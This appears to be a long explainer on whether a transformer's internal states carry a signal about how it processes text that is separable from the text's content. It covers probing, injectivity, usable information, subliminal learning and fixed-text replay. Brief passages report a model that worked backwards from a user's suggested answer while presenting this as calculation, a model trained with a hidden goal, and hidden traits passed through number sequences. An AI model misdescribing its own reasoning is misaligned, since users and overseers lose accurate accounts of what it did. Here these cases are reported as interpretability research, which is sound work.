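# Can a signal about how a transformer processes text be separated from what the text says?

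## Transformers, their internal states and the question

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of text fragments and computes a score for every fragment that might come next. Almost all large language models are transformers. To compute the scores, the network produces many intermediate values, called its internal states, and researchers have found that these carry much of the text's topic and meaning. It is less clear whether they also carry a readable signal about the processing, meaning how the model gets from input to output, for instance by recalling an answer or by working one out. Any such signal would be in the same numbers as the meaning and might vary with it, so finding the signal would not be enough to separate it from the meaning.

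### From a prompt to an answer

A short sum can illustrate most of the machinery. Given "147 + 255 =", the model first splits the text into tokens, the units it works with. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, reads 147 and 255 as one token each and can produce 402 as one token, whereas Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B work digit by digit and have to produce 4, 0 and 2 in turn, as *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes. One-token answers are useful for research because the network computes the whole answer in a single run. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B gets about 99% of such three-digit sums right.

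Each token becomes a vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B. Much of the vocabulary for what happens there comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who call the vector kept for each token its *residual stream*. A layer never replaces this vector. It reads it, computes something, and adds the result back in. If *H*ₗ stands for the vectors of all tokens after layer *l*, and *G*ₗ for what that layer computes, then

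*H*ₗ = *H*ₗ₋₁ + *G*ₗ(*H*ₗ₋₁)

and the stream at any depth is simply the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Its value after a given layer is the *hidden state*.

A layer has two parts. The feed-forward part (also called the MLP, for multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. Attention moves information between tokens through several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from every token's vector. It scores the current token's query against the keys of that token and the earlier ones, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. These weights are the *attention pattern*. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, *r*ᵢ = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ, where *A*ᵢⱼ is the weight that token *i* gives to token *j*, and writes a transformed version of *r*ᵢ into the current token's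 stream.

Elhage and colleagues point out that a head's queries and keys determine which tokens it attends to, while its values separately determine what information it takes from them. This makes attention patterns a promising place to look for a signal about processing, although the queries and keys are themselves computed from vectors full of content.

In the sum, the model predicts the answer from the last token, and information about 147 or 255 can reach that token only through attention. *All for One* (2025) tested how much of this transfer Llama-3-8B needs to add three numbers. From a certain layer onwards, the experiment let only the last token attend to other tokens and restricted every other token to itself. Performance stayed high, so the addition itself can take place at the last token.

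After the final layer, a step called unembedding turns the hidden state into one score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and sampling picks a token, either by taking the most probable one or by drawing at random. In a random draw, a setting called temperature controls how strongly the likely tokens dominate. Each run yields one new token, as *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains for non-experts. The program then appends that token to the input and runs the model again to get the next one.

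A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens (a rule called causal masking), so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows. Software therefore stores them in a *KV cache* instead of recomputing them for each new token. The model could recompute everything in the cache from the text, but in practice each new token's attention reads from the cache.

### Reading a hidden state with a probe

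To find out what a hidden state holds, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts some property from internal states. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, applied this standard method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Yan fed the model sums, recorded the hidden state at the last token after every layer, and labelled each sum by whether a given column (ones, tens or hundreds) produced a carry. A separate probe for each layer computed *o* = *Wh* + *b*, where *h* is the hidden state and *o* holds one score per label. Training adjusted *W* and *b*, but not the language model, to make the probe's probabilities fit the labels.

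Yan then tested the probes on sums that were not in their training data. Carries and non-carries were equally common, so guessing would have scored 50%. Accuracy began to climb around layer 14 and came close to 100% by layer 19 for all three columns. Probes that picked the total from ten neighbouring values, such as 500 to 509, also levelled off near 100% at about that depth. For comparison, Yan applied the model's own unembedding step to the intermediate states, a method called the logit lens. With this method, the right answer did not rank first until somewhere between layers 23 and 31. Probes could thus read the total several layers before the model would have given it as its answer.

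The test on unseen sums is essential because, with thousands of numbers in each hidden state and a modest set of examples, a linear classifier can often fit any labelling, even a random one. High accuracy on the training examples therefore proves very little, and accuracy on held-out examples is stronger evidence only for inputs that differ from the training data in the same ways. Yan found that a probe for the hundreds digit of a result, trained on addition, scored above 80% on multiplication but only 60 to 70% on subtraction. Similarly, a probe meant to detect a style of reasoning may have learned the topics of its training texts instead, and testing it on more texts about those topics would not expose the mistake.

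The probes cannot establish that the model performs the carry, although Yan takes the carry's presence in the model's states to favour computation over rote memory. Anyone who sees the sum 147 + 255 can work out whether it produces a carry, so a probe that finds the carry has read content. The model also may not use what a probe can read. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) studied a transformer that gives one digit of a number in a chosen base. It found the intermediate quantities of a plausible algorithm in the transformer's states, but the route that formed the answer did not transmit them.

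### One answer, two procedures

Suppose a model answers "147 + 255 =" with 402 in two runs, recalling a stored answer in one and calculating it in the other. Could an observer of the model's internal states tell which run was which without relying on what the text says?

A neural network need not calculate the way people do on paper. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes an addition module that computes 6 + 8 modulo 2, modulo 5, modulo 10 and so on in parallel, where "modulo" means keeping only the remainder after division. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the total at about 92, while another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95.

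The second pathway relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, so the calculation itself involves recall. In other cases, recall and calculation run in parallel. When the same model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one pathway went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, while another went directly from Dallas to Austin. Whether a model recalled or calculated an answer will therefore often depend on which pathway contributed more.

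A model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, its reply described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but they had found no sign of that method in its computation. Written reasoning can also misdescribe the computation. For the square root of 0.64, their tracing showed a real calculation behind the written steps. For the cosine of 23423, where the user had suggested an answer, the model worked backwards from the suggestion to an intermediate value that would lead to it, and presented this as a calculation. These are selected cases. Their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It relies on a simplified substitute for the model, though they checked the main steps by suppressing components in the original.

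Final answers can reveal even less about the procedure. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers, changing only the random starting weights. All of the models they compared sorted perfectly at that length. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some models lost no accuracy and others fell to about zero, so the two groups had been sorting in different ways. The models that needed both layers also sorted longer lists almost perfectly, while the others failed. An observer with access to the attention patterns could have seen a difference without testing longer lists, because at the training length the first attention layer gave noticeable weight to an average of about 1.5 tokens in one group and about 3.6 in the other.

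That result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to identify a model's procedure from its internal states, but it compares two sets of models. Comparing two runs of the same model is harder. Apart from small numerical noise, a transformer's layers are deterministic, and randomness enters only when the program samples a token from the final probabilities. The same weights and input therefore produce the same internal states and the same procedure. If two runs of one model differ in procedure, the model must have received different input beforehand.

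One could, for instance, put a solved example before the sum 147 + 255. The model can copy the answer if the example is "147 + 255 = 402", but has to find 402 some other way if the example is "359 + 276 = 635". A probe could probably tell these runs apart, but it might do so by detecting whether 402 appears earlier in the prompt, which is part of what the text says.

Procedure and content can also be correlated when the experimenter has not arranged it. In many of the sorting models that relied on both layers, the procedure varied with the numbers in the list. The first attention layer was sufficient whenever the next number in order was only one higher, and the second mattered when the gap was larger.

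The same worry applies to direct attempts to find recall and reasoning inside language models. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts a claim by Hong and colleagues that a single direction in a model's vector space can separate inputs that call for reasoning from inputs that call for a remembered fact. But these two kinds of question also read differently, so the separation alone doesn't show whether the direction marks the procedure or the type of question. *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) came closer to holding the input constant. It trained models to answer certain sums with an arbitrary memorised tag, then compared internal states on nearly identical sums, some of which the models answered with the tag and others with the correct total. The inputs barely differ, but a reader can still tell the two cases apart from the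 outputs. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) still described it as unclear whether recall and reasoning rely on shared or separable mechanisms.

### Content, form and procedure

So far, the rival explanation for an apparent signal of procedure has been content, meaning what a text is about and what it says. Form is another possible explanation, and it is easier to overlook. It includes the text's length, the position of each token, layout and style. "147 + 255 =" and "What do you get if you add 255 to 147?" have the same content but differ in form. One would have to test whether a model also handles them by different procedures.

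Internal states carry form as well as content. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) averaged the hidden states of DeepSeek-V3, a very large open model, over sentences that share a grammatical structure, and separately over sentences that share a meaning. Subtracting the structure average from a sentence's hidden state strongly affected its similarity to sentences with the same structure, and subtracting the meaning average did the same for sentences with the same meaning. At least part of the information about structure, and part of the information about meaning, can therefore be subtracted from the hidden states.

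A signal can be independent of a text's meaning and still carry no information about how the model processes the text. Lindsey and colleagues found an example in a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. One internal component was active on all 100 short questions and statements when they were formatted as a chat, but on only 1 of the 100 when the same texts stood alone. Its activity followed the layout whatever the subject, so it would tell an observer only that the text was a chat, which is already visible in the text. The researchers had to suppress this component and others like it, and see what changed, to learn that they also influenced the model's replies.

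Experiments on how a model processes text often run into this problem, because the simplest way to change the processing is to tell the model to work differently. A model told to reason step by step tends to write more, perhaps in numbered lines. A probe can then distinguish these runs from others by token position or layout, with high accuracy on held-out topics, without detecting any difference in procedure.

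*Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content*, posted in March 2026 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, claimed to have found a signal that survives such objections. It reported that internal readings from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, reveal which of several ways of reasoning the model is following, even when the instructions call for the same plain prose throughout. If the claim holds, an observer could learn something that outputs alone do not show. For example, the two groups of sorting models gave the same answers on lists of 16, and those answers did not reveal which of them would fail on a longer list.

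## What non-semantic and orthogonal can mean

The title of the LessWrong post describes its signal as orthogonal to semantic content. The strongest reading is that the internal states hold information about the processing that is nowhere in the model's input, which is impossible. Weaker readings can be true, but they need different kinds of evidence.

### Why the states cannot add to the input

Suppose an experimenter has a model write texts in two modes. A mode is a way of processing that an experimenter tries to induce, usually by instruction. For example, one prompt might ask the model to argue by analogy and another to reason step by step. Let *P* be the prompt, *Y* the text the model then writes, and *S* all of its internal states. With fixed weights, *P* and *Y* determine *S*, because *Y* records the outcome of any random sampling.

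The *mutual information* I(*A*; *B*) is the average number of bits by which knowing *B* reduces the uncertainty about *A*. If the two modes are equally common, an observer starts with one bit of uncertainty, and a signal that always reveals the mode provides one bit. The *data-processing inequality*, a basic theorem of information theory, holds that no computation on data can increase the data's mutual information with anything else. Since the model computes *S* from *P* and *Y*,

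I(mode; *S*) ≤ I(mode; *P*, *Y*)

This is hardly a restriction while the prompt contains the instruction, because anyone who reads *P* knows the mode. A probe could score perfectly just by detecting the instruction. To prevent this, the experimenter can use fixed-text replay, which means feeding the finished text through the model again under a neutral prompt. If that prompt is the same for both modes, only *Y* can make a difference to the replayed states, and

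I(mode; *S*) ≤ I(mode; *Y*)

Any information about the mode in the replayed states must therefore also be in the text, so no probe on those states can be more accurate than the best possible reader of the text. For the model that arrived at 402 once by recall and once by calculation, replaying "147 + 255 = 402" produces the same states both times, so a probe could only guess which method the model had used. The stricter bound holds only if the states are recomputed from the text alone. If the experimenter deletes the instruction but keeps the KV cache from the original run, the states still depend on *P*.

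A similar argument rules out a signal that is statistically independent of the whole input. Any measurement of the states is a function of *P* and *Y*, so if it were independent of them, it would be the same for every input and could not distinguish between modes.

### Recovering the input from the states

The inequality only sets an upper limit. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, any two different prompts give different hidden states at the last token after the final layer of a decoder-only transformer, the type described above. This holds even though attention averages over many tokens and normalisation discards scale. A function that gives different outputs for different inputs is called *injective*.

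The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and components that are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness) as functions of the weights. It also assumes that the starting weights are drawn from a continuous distribution and that training takes a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' last-token states as a function of the weights. Because of the smoothness, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a thin curve on a plane. A single setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states rules out the first case. For example, an attention head can make the last token attend almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of being in the measure-zero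 set. A gradient-descent step cannot collapse a region with volume onto such a set, so the result still holds after training.

Someone could still build a counterexample by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same starting vector. The theorem also applies to exact real numbers, but computers round. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore searched for collisions, where different prompts produce the same state. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts from encyclopedia articles, web text and code, about 5 billion pairs in all, and found no collision in any layer of the models they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last, both above the collision threshold of 0.000001.

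They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model in GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B. They again found no collisions, and rounding the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits produced none. These tests cover a tiny share of all possible prompts, but they suggest that rounding matters little in practice.

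Nikolaou and colleagues also turned the theorem into an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from the model's weights and the hidden states of all its tokens at one layer. Because of causal masking, the first token's state depends on that token alone. SipIt runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the observed state, keeps that token, and repeats the search for the next position. For *T* tokens and a vocabulary of size |*V*|, this takes at most *T*|*V*| trials, and in practice far fewer, because SipIt uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds, compared with over an hour when it tried candidates in random order. It also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at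 each position.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a different search method on GPT-2 and recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts exactly. In their comparison on 100 prompts, SipIt recovered all 100. Their method recovered content words almost perfectly. Its errors were mostly near misses on common function words, whose starting vectors lie close together.

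Injectivity turns the data-processing inequality into an equality, so the complete states hold exactly the information in the input. High probe accuracy can therefore show that some of this information is available in a particular form, but not that the states contain anything beyond the prompt and the text.

### Independence from a topic

A measurement of the states can still be independent of a coarse description of the content. Suppose a model writes about 20 topics, each equally often in two modes, and a measurement *Z* is high in one mode and low in the other whatever the topic. Then I(*Z*; topic) = 0 and I(*Z*; mode) = 1 bit. This is compatible with the inequality because *Z* can depend on other features of the text, such as sentence length or choice of connectives.

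Many features of a text could be independent of its topic. A topic label with 20 possible values carries at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. A text of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 could in principle carry about 3,400 bits. Real language is far more predictable than this maximum implies, but a topic label still leaves out nearly everything in a text. Independence from topic is therefore a modest claim. Claiming independence from content becomes stronger as the description of the content becomes more detailed, and independence is impossible once the description is the exact prompt and text.

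The claim also holds only for a stated set of inputs. If the experimenter had used one mode mainly for cooking and the other mainly for astronomy, the same measurement would have predicted the topic well.

### Information that a reader can use

A property can also be in the text even though a given kind of reader cannot extract it. This possibility came up in a dispute about what probes are for. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, an earlier transformer that reads whole sentences, and assumed that it never produces the same vector for two different tokens in context. Under that assumption, a sentence's vectors hold exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does, so no probe is needed to tell whether they contain syntax, and a perfect probe would teach researchers something about language but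 nothing about BERT. They concluded that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can, since a weaker one only underestimates the information.

In their experiments, BERT's vectors yielded more information about parts of speech than fastText's context-independent vectors in only five of eleven languages. Some of the estimated gains were negative. The true gain can't be negative, and they attributed these estimates to limited training data. They accepted that BERT might make grammatical information easier to extract, and urged others to define ease of extraction rigorously.

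Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had recently proposed a suitable definition. Classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues instead specify a *predictive family* *V*, the set of predictors that the observer may use. Each predictor *f* takes an observation *x* and returns a probability for every possible label *m*. The uncertainty that remains is the average loss of the best predictor in the family,

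H_V(*M* | *X*) = inf E[−log₂ *f*[*x*](*m*)], with *f* ranging over *V*,

and the *usable information* is the amount by which the observation reduces it:

I_V(*X* → *M*) = H_V(*M*) − H_V(*M* | *X*)

Here H_V(*M*) is the lowest loss without any observation. The family *V* must allow the observer to ignore *X*, so usable information is never negative. If *V* contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

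With a restricted family, computation can increase the usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. To an observer with unlimited computing power, the encrypted and plain versions are equally informative about the message's topic. A language-processing program can find the topic only in the plain version, so decryption creates usable information without adding information in the classical sense.

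A small example shows how a transformer could do something similar. Let *a* = 1 if the opening sentence of a text contains a number and *b* = 1 if the closing sentence does, and suppose that the two features are independent and each occurs in half of the texts. Suppose further that texts in mode 1 have a number in exactly one of the two places, so that mode = *a* XOR *b*:

| *a* | *b* | Mode |
|---|---|---|
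| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Together, *a* and *b* determine the mode, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. A logistic reader estimates the probability of mode 1 as σ(*w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c*), where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Neither feature helps this reader, because half of the texts with *a* = 1 are in each mode, and likewise for *b*. The average loss is a convex function of *w*₁, *w*₂ and *c*, and its slope is zero when all three are zero, so the best logistic reader gives mode 1 a probability of ½ for every text. Its loss is 1 bit, the same as without any observation, so it gets 0 bits of usable information.

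Two units in a feed-forward layer are enough to change this. With ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers by zero, they can compute

*h* = ReLU(*a* + *b*) − 2 ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1)

which equals 1 in mode 1 and 0 in mode 0. A logistic reader of *h* can bring its loss as close to zero as one likes, so it gets 1 bit. The hidden state contains nothing that was not in the text, but the model has done the part of the work that this reader could not do. The same gap can arise with real representations: a strongly nonlinear encoding, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out, can combine high total information with low usable information.

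To measure what internal states add for a given reader, one can use conditional probing, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, based on an extension of usable information. The procedure trains one probe on a baseline *B* together with the internal state *h*, and another on *B* with zeros in place of *h*. The difference in their performance estimates

I_V(*h* → *M* | *B*) = H_V(*M* | *B*) − H_V(*M* | *B*, *h*)

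Comparing a probe on *h* alone with a probe on *B* alone can hide what *h* adds. If *h* encodes only those aspects of a property that *B* lacks, it may score worse than *B* despite adding a great deal. When Hewitt and colleagues made this comparison in RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available in the input layer faded, while the rest persisted to deeper layers. In ELMo, an older network, conditioning on the input layer halved the gap between two layers for coarse parts of speech, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits.

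In a test for modes, *B* would be the text reader's input, such as word counts or a text embedding. In the XOR example, *B* consists of *a* and *b*, and *h* adds a full bit of usable information for a logistic reader. The ordinary conditional mutual information I(mode; *h* | *a*, *b*) is still zero, because *a* and *b* determine *h*. A claim that replayed states reveal more than the text can therefore only be about usable information, and it always depends on the class of readers. For example, *h* would add nothing for a small neural network that learned the XOR from *a* and *b* directly.

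Hewitt and colleagues accept the mathematics of Pimentel and colleagues, but hold that estimating mutual information was never the purpose of probing. This seems right for the question of modes too. An observer with limited time and data may benefit greatly from a state in which the model has already done computation that the observer would otherwise need to do. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) includes the observer's effort in its measure. Suppose Alice has the hidden states and their labels, while Bob has only the states. The measure is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to reconstruct the labels, including the bits needed to convey the probe. Two representations that both allow a perfect probe may still differ on this measure if one needs a more complicated probe.

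### A preference hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, text carries something ordinary readers miss. In the standard experiment, a system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and the teacher then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. The researchers keep only the replies made up entirely of numbers and separators, and train a "student" on them. The student starts as a copy of the same model without the prompt. After training, it names cats as its favorite animal more often than it did before.

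Cloud and colleagues also found that language models could not infer the animal by inspecting the numbers, as Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, recount. Hu and colleagues argue that the numbers nonetheless contain enough information to identify the teacher's prompt. Let *s*\* be that prompt and *s* any other. If the original model receives *s* and has to predict the teacher's replies, its expected loss is

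*L*(*s*) = constant + D_KL(*p*(· | *s*\*) ‖ *p*(· | *s*)), averaged over the queries,

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero only if they are the same. By extending the injectivity theorem from hidden states to output probabilities, Hu and colleagues conclude that only *s*\* itself brings it to zero. Real datasets are finite and filtered, so the argument doesn't guarantee success in practice, but it suggests looking for the prompt under which the model predicts the data best.

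Their method, SALVE, first uses gradients to find 128 vectors that replace the system prompt and make the numbers as predictable as possible. It then asks the model to put these vectors into words, and builds up a prompt sentence by sentence, keeping the versions under which the model predicts the data best. In five runs for each of four animals, 18 of the 20 prompts named the right animal. For comparison, Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini propose prompts over many rounds, showing it examples of the data and the scores of its earlier proposals. None of its 20 final prompts named the animal.

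Both methods search for a prompt that explains the same text, but SALVE also has access to the weights of the model that produced it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, by Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), helps to explain why access to the weights matters. They measured the average shift that the teacher's prompt causes in the model's residual stream, compared with a neutral prompt. This shift is a *steering vector*, a direction that researchers can add to the hidden states to change a model's behaviour. Removing it from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Adding it to a model without the prompt was enough to produce numbers that transmitted the preference.

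Blank and colleagues report that a steering vector has some effects specific to the model as well as effects related to the vector's meaning. In Qwen2.5-7B, it changes which numbers the model tends to write. A steering vector from Qwen made Qwen's own numbers easier to predict, while vectors from OLMo-3-7B made them harder. A reader without Qwen's weights therefore lacks something like a key to the numbers.

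Subliminal learning is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. The transfer was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when the full model was trained. It also depended on the prompt. One student trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers to questions about animals under that prompt, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

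However, these results mostly concern what the student learns. SALVE also recovered the animal from datasets that had little effect on students, including datasets from two Llama models. Hu and colleagues then produced subliminal learning in the same models by changing how they trained the students. Weak transfer to a student is therefore poor evidence that the trait is absent from the text.

A fondness for cats is a trait, and these experiments give no evidence that the teacher used a different procedure to continue the sequences. But the teacher's prompt plays the same role as an instruction meant to induce a mode. Such an instruction might leave equally faint traces in a model's choice of words, and a probe on the replayed states might detect those traces rather than a difference in procedure.

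### Right angles, independence and intervention

The word "orthogonal" can refer to angles, to statistics or to causes, and evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

In geometry, two directions *u* and *v* are orthogonal if they are at right angles, so that *u* · *v* = 0. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are usually close to orthogonal. The cosine of the angle between two random unit vectors in *d* dimensions has an average of 0. If we rotate the space so that one vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's *d* coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square has an average of 1/*d*, and the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√*d*. In the 3,072 dimensions of Llama 3.2 3B's residual stream, that is about 0.018, which puts about 95% of random pairs within about two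 degrees of a right angle. If the relevant directions all lay in a 100-dimensional subspace, the standard deviation would still be only 0.1.

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* shows that a right angle between vectors can mean little. It repeats an analysis by Park and colleagues, who had found certain right angles among the vectors for related concepts in a hierarchy, such as "animal" and "mammal". The same analysis produced right angles for joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions, and for categories of random words.

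Two directions can be orthogonal even when the quantities they encode are statistically dependent. Suppose a hidden state is *h* = *te*₁ + *me*₂, where *t* is a topic score, *m* is a mode score, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are orthogonal. Suppose also that *m* = 0.8*t* + 0.6*n*, where *t* and *n* are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Then *m* also has variance 1, and its correlation with *t* is 0.8. An observer who reads only the mode axis can correctly guess the sign of the topic score about 80% of the time. Deleting the topic axis would leave this information in place, which is a problem for methods that try to erase content from hidden states.

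The covariance between the readings along two directions *u* and *v* is *u*ᵀΣ*v*, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states over the chosen texts. This is zero for every pair of orthogonal directions only if the states vary equally in all directions. Zero covariance also does not ensure independence. In the XOR example, the mode is even independent of *a* and of *b* separately, although the two together determine it. Similarly, a signal could pass separate tests against topic, sentiment and length and still be predictable from a combination of them.

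Whether two directions are orthogonal depends on the choice of inner product. At the end of the network, each token's logit is the ordinary inner product of the hidden vector (after normalisation) with a vector for that token. Multiplying all the hidden vectors by an invertible matrix *B* and all the token vectors by the transpose of *B*⁻¹ leaves every logit unchanged, but it can change the angles between hidden directions. For example, if *B* sends (1, 0) to itself and (0, 1) to (1, 1), two hidden directions that were at right angles are now 45 degrees apart. Park and colleagues choose an inner product by rescaling the space with the covariance matrix of the token vectors. This may be a sensible choice, but directions that are orthogonal under it need not be orthogonal under the ordinary inner product.

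A signal is causally orthogonal to content if intervening on the signal changes how the model processes the text without changing what the text is about, and intervening on the content leaves the signal unchanged. Perpendicular axes and statistical independence don't guarantee this. If a later layer multiplies *t* by *m*, changing *m* alters the effect of *t* on the output, even if the two scores lie on perpendicular axes and are independent across all the texts in the experiment. The steering vectors of Blank and colleagues show a similar entanglement in a real model. Adding one of these vectors changed content, namely which animals the model named as its favorites, and also left traces in the model's number sequences, which had nothing to do with animals.

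## Changing the processing while holding the content fixed

Identical input produces identical internal states, so an experimenter who wants a language model to process the same content in two ways must change another part of the input or edit the states directly. Researchers have five main designs for this, and the stronger ones rule out more rival explanations.

### Instructed modes and crossed topics

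The weakest design gives the model a different instruction for each mode and uses a probe to distinguish the resulting internal states. If the probe succeeds, the states depend on the prompt, but almost any change of prompt alters them. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) measured the size of this change as ‖*X*ᴮ − *X*ᴬ‖² / ‖*X*ᴬ‖², where *X*ᴬ and *X*ᴮ are the activations under prompts A and B. The change was largest when one of the two prompts was irrelevant, and smallest between two specific questions about the same attribute. Two differently worded mode instructions would therefore produce different states even if the model did the task the same way.

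A commenter on *Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content*, the LessWrong post about Llama 3.2 3B, asked whether any analysis of the network had confirmed that the prompts induced different kinds of processing. Without that confirmation, the commenter objected, the experiment might amount to training a classifier to separate prompts about X from prompts about Y.

The author replied that the model had written about every topic, such as how to ride a bike, in each of five modes, so the assigned topic gave no clue to the mode. The classifier was also tested only on topics missing from its training data, so it could not succeed by relying on clues that work for only one topic, such as a mention of skating if every analogy for cycling happened to include one.

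Crossing does not remove the instruction from the context, and it leaves differences of form, such as length or the number of questions in the text. It also doesn't hold the content fully fixed. A model told to explain by analogy why the sky is blue may write about billiard balls. If all the analogy texts include a second subject, a probe can learn to detect the presence of a second subject on any topic, which is a fact about what the text says.

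### The same question in different words

Short questions allow tighter control because the experimenter can fix both the meaning and the answer. In 2026 work on the geometry of the residual stream, Guda wrote 224 questions in 14 groups, drawn from arithmetic, logic, factual recall and linguistics. Questions in a group share a meaning and a one-token answer but differ in four features of form: the phrasing, the way the question restricts the answer, a cluttered preamble and an instruction about output format. Each feature has two settings, and each group contains all 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so comparing the eight versions with a preamble to the eight without one isolates the preamble's effect.

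Guda used these questions to measure how many directions the hidden states spread out in, as given by the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along the *i*-th principal direction. The ratio equals *k* when *k* directions share all the variance equally. Changing the surface features barely altered the spread, but including more questions that really differed, with the total number of prompts held fixed, widened it substantially.

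This suggests that form accounts for little of the overall variation, but a probe can still detect a small shift if it is consistent. The questions are therefore most useful as a control. If a probe for modes responds as strongly to a cluttered preamble as to a change of mode, it is probably detecting form. The design can't show what a change of method looks like, because there is no evidence that the model solves the cluttered version differently.

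### Fixed-text replay

Longer answers raise a further problem, because a model that receives two different instructions will rarely write the same text twice. Fixed-text replay gets around this by supplying the text. An experimenter can proceed as follows:

1. Let the model write texts under each mode's instruction and under a neutral prompt, and save the exact tokens.
2. Replay each text under the prompt that produced it, and check that the internal states match those of the original run.
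3. Replay all the texts under one neutral prompt.
4. Replay all the texts under every mode's instruction, including instructions that did not produce them.
5. Confirm that the text's tokens are identical in every pass, and record the length of each prompt.

The check in step 2 should succeed because the layers are deterministic. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) ran this check on a model's own generated tokens and got identical probe scores in every layer. A mismatch would point to a mistake, such as splitting the saved text into different tokens.

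Step 5 can follow *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which compared a model's internal processing under two identities set by the system prompt. The model wrote each reply once, under a neutral prompt, and then processed that reply under both identities. The study used a hash to confirm that the reply's tokens were the same each time. It also recorded the difference in prompt length, because a longer prompt shifts the position of every later token.

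The results then have a fairly simple reading:

| Comparison | Result | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Texts from different modes, same neutral prompt | The signal survives | The text carries it |
| Texts from different modes, same neutral prompt | The signal vanishes | It depended on the original prompt being in context |
| Same text, different instructions | The states differ | The model has stored the instruction, changed its procedure, or both |

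The experimenter should train a new probe on the replayed states before concluding that a signal has vanished. The old probe may fail only because the neutral prompt has moved all the states to a different region of activation space.

Many signals will weaken but not disappear when the processing changes and the text stays the same. In *Activations as Features* (2025), linear probes predicted essay grades from the internal states of Llama-2-7B as it read the essays. The probes did best when the model also saw the essay question and an instruction. They did worst when it saw only the essay, but the agreement score was still 0.527, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The essays carried part of the information, and the surrounding prompt made more of it available to the probe.

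The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) warns that the same reasoning text can produce different hidden states under different prompts. Every token of the text can attend to the instruction and copy information from it. A probe might then output "analogy" in the middle of a text even though the model is processing that text in its usual way.

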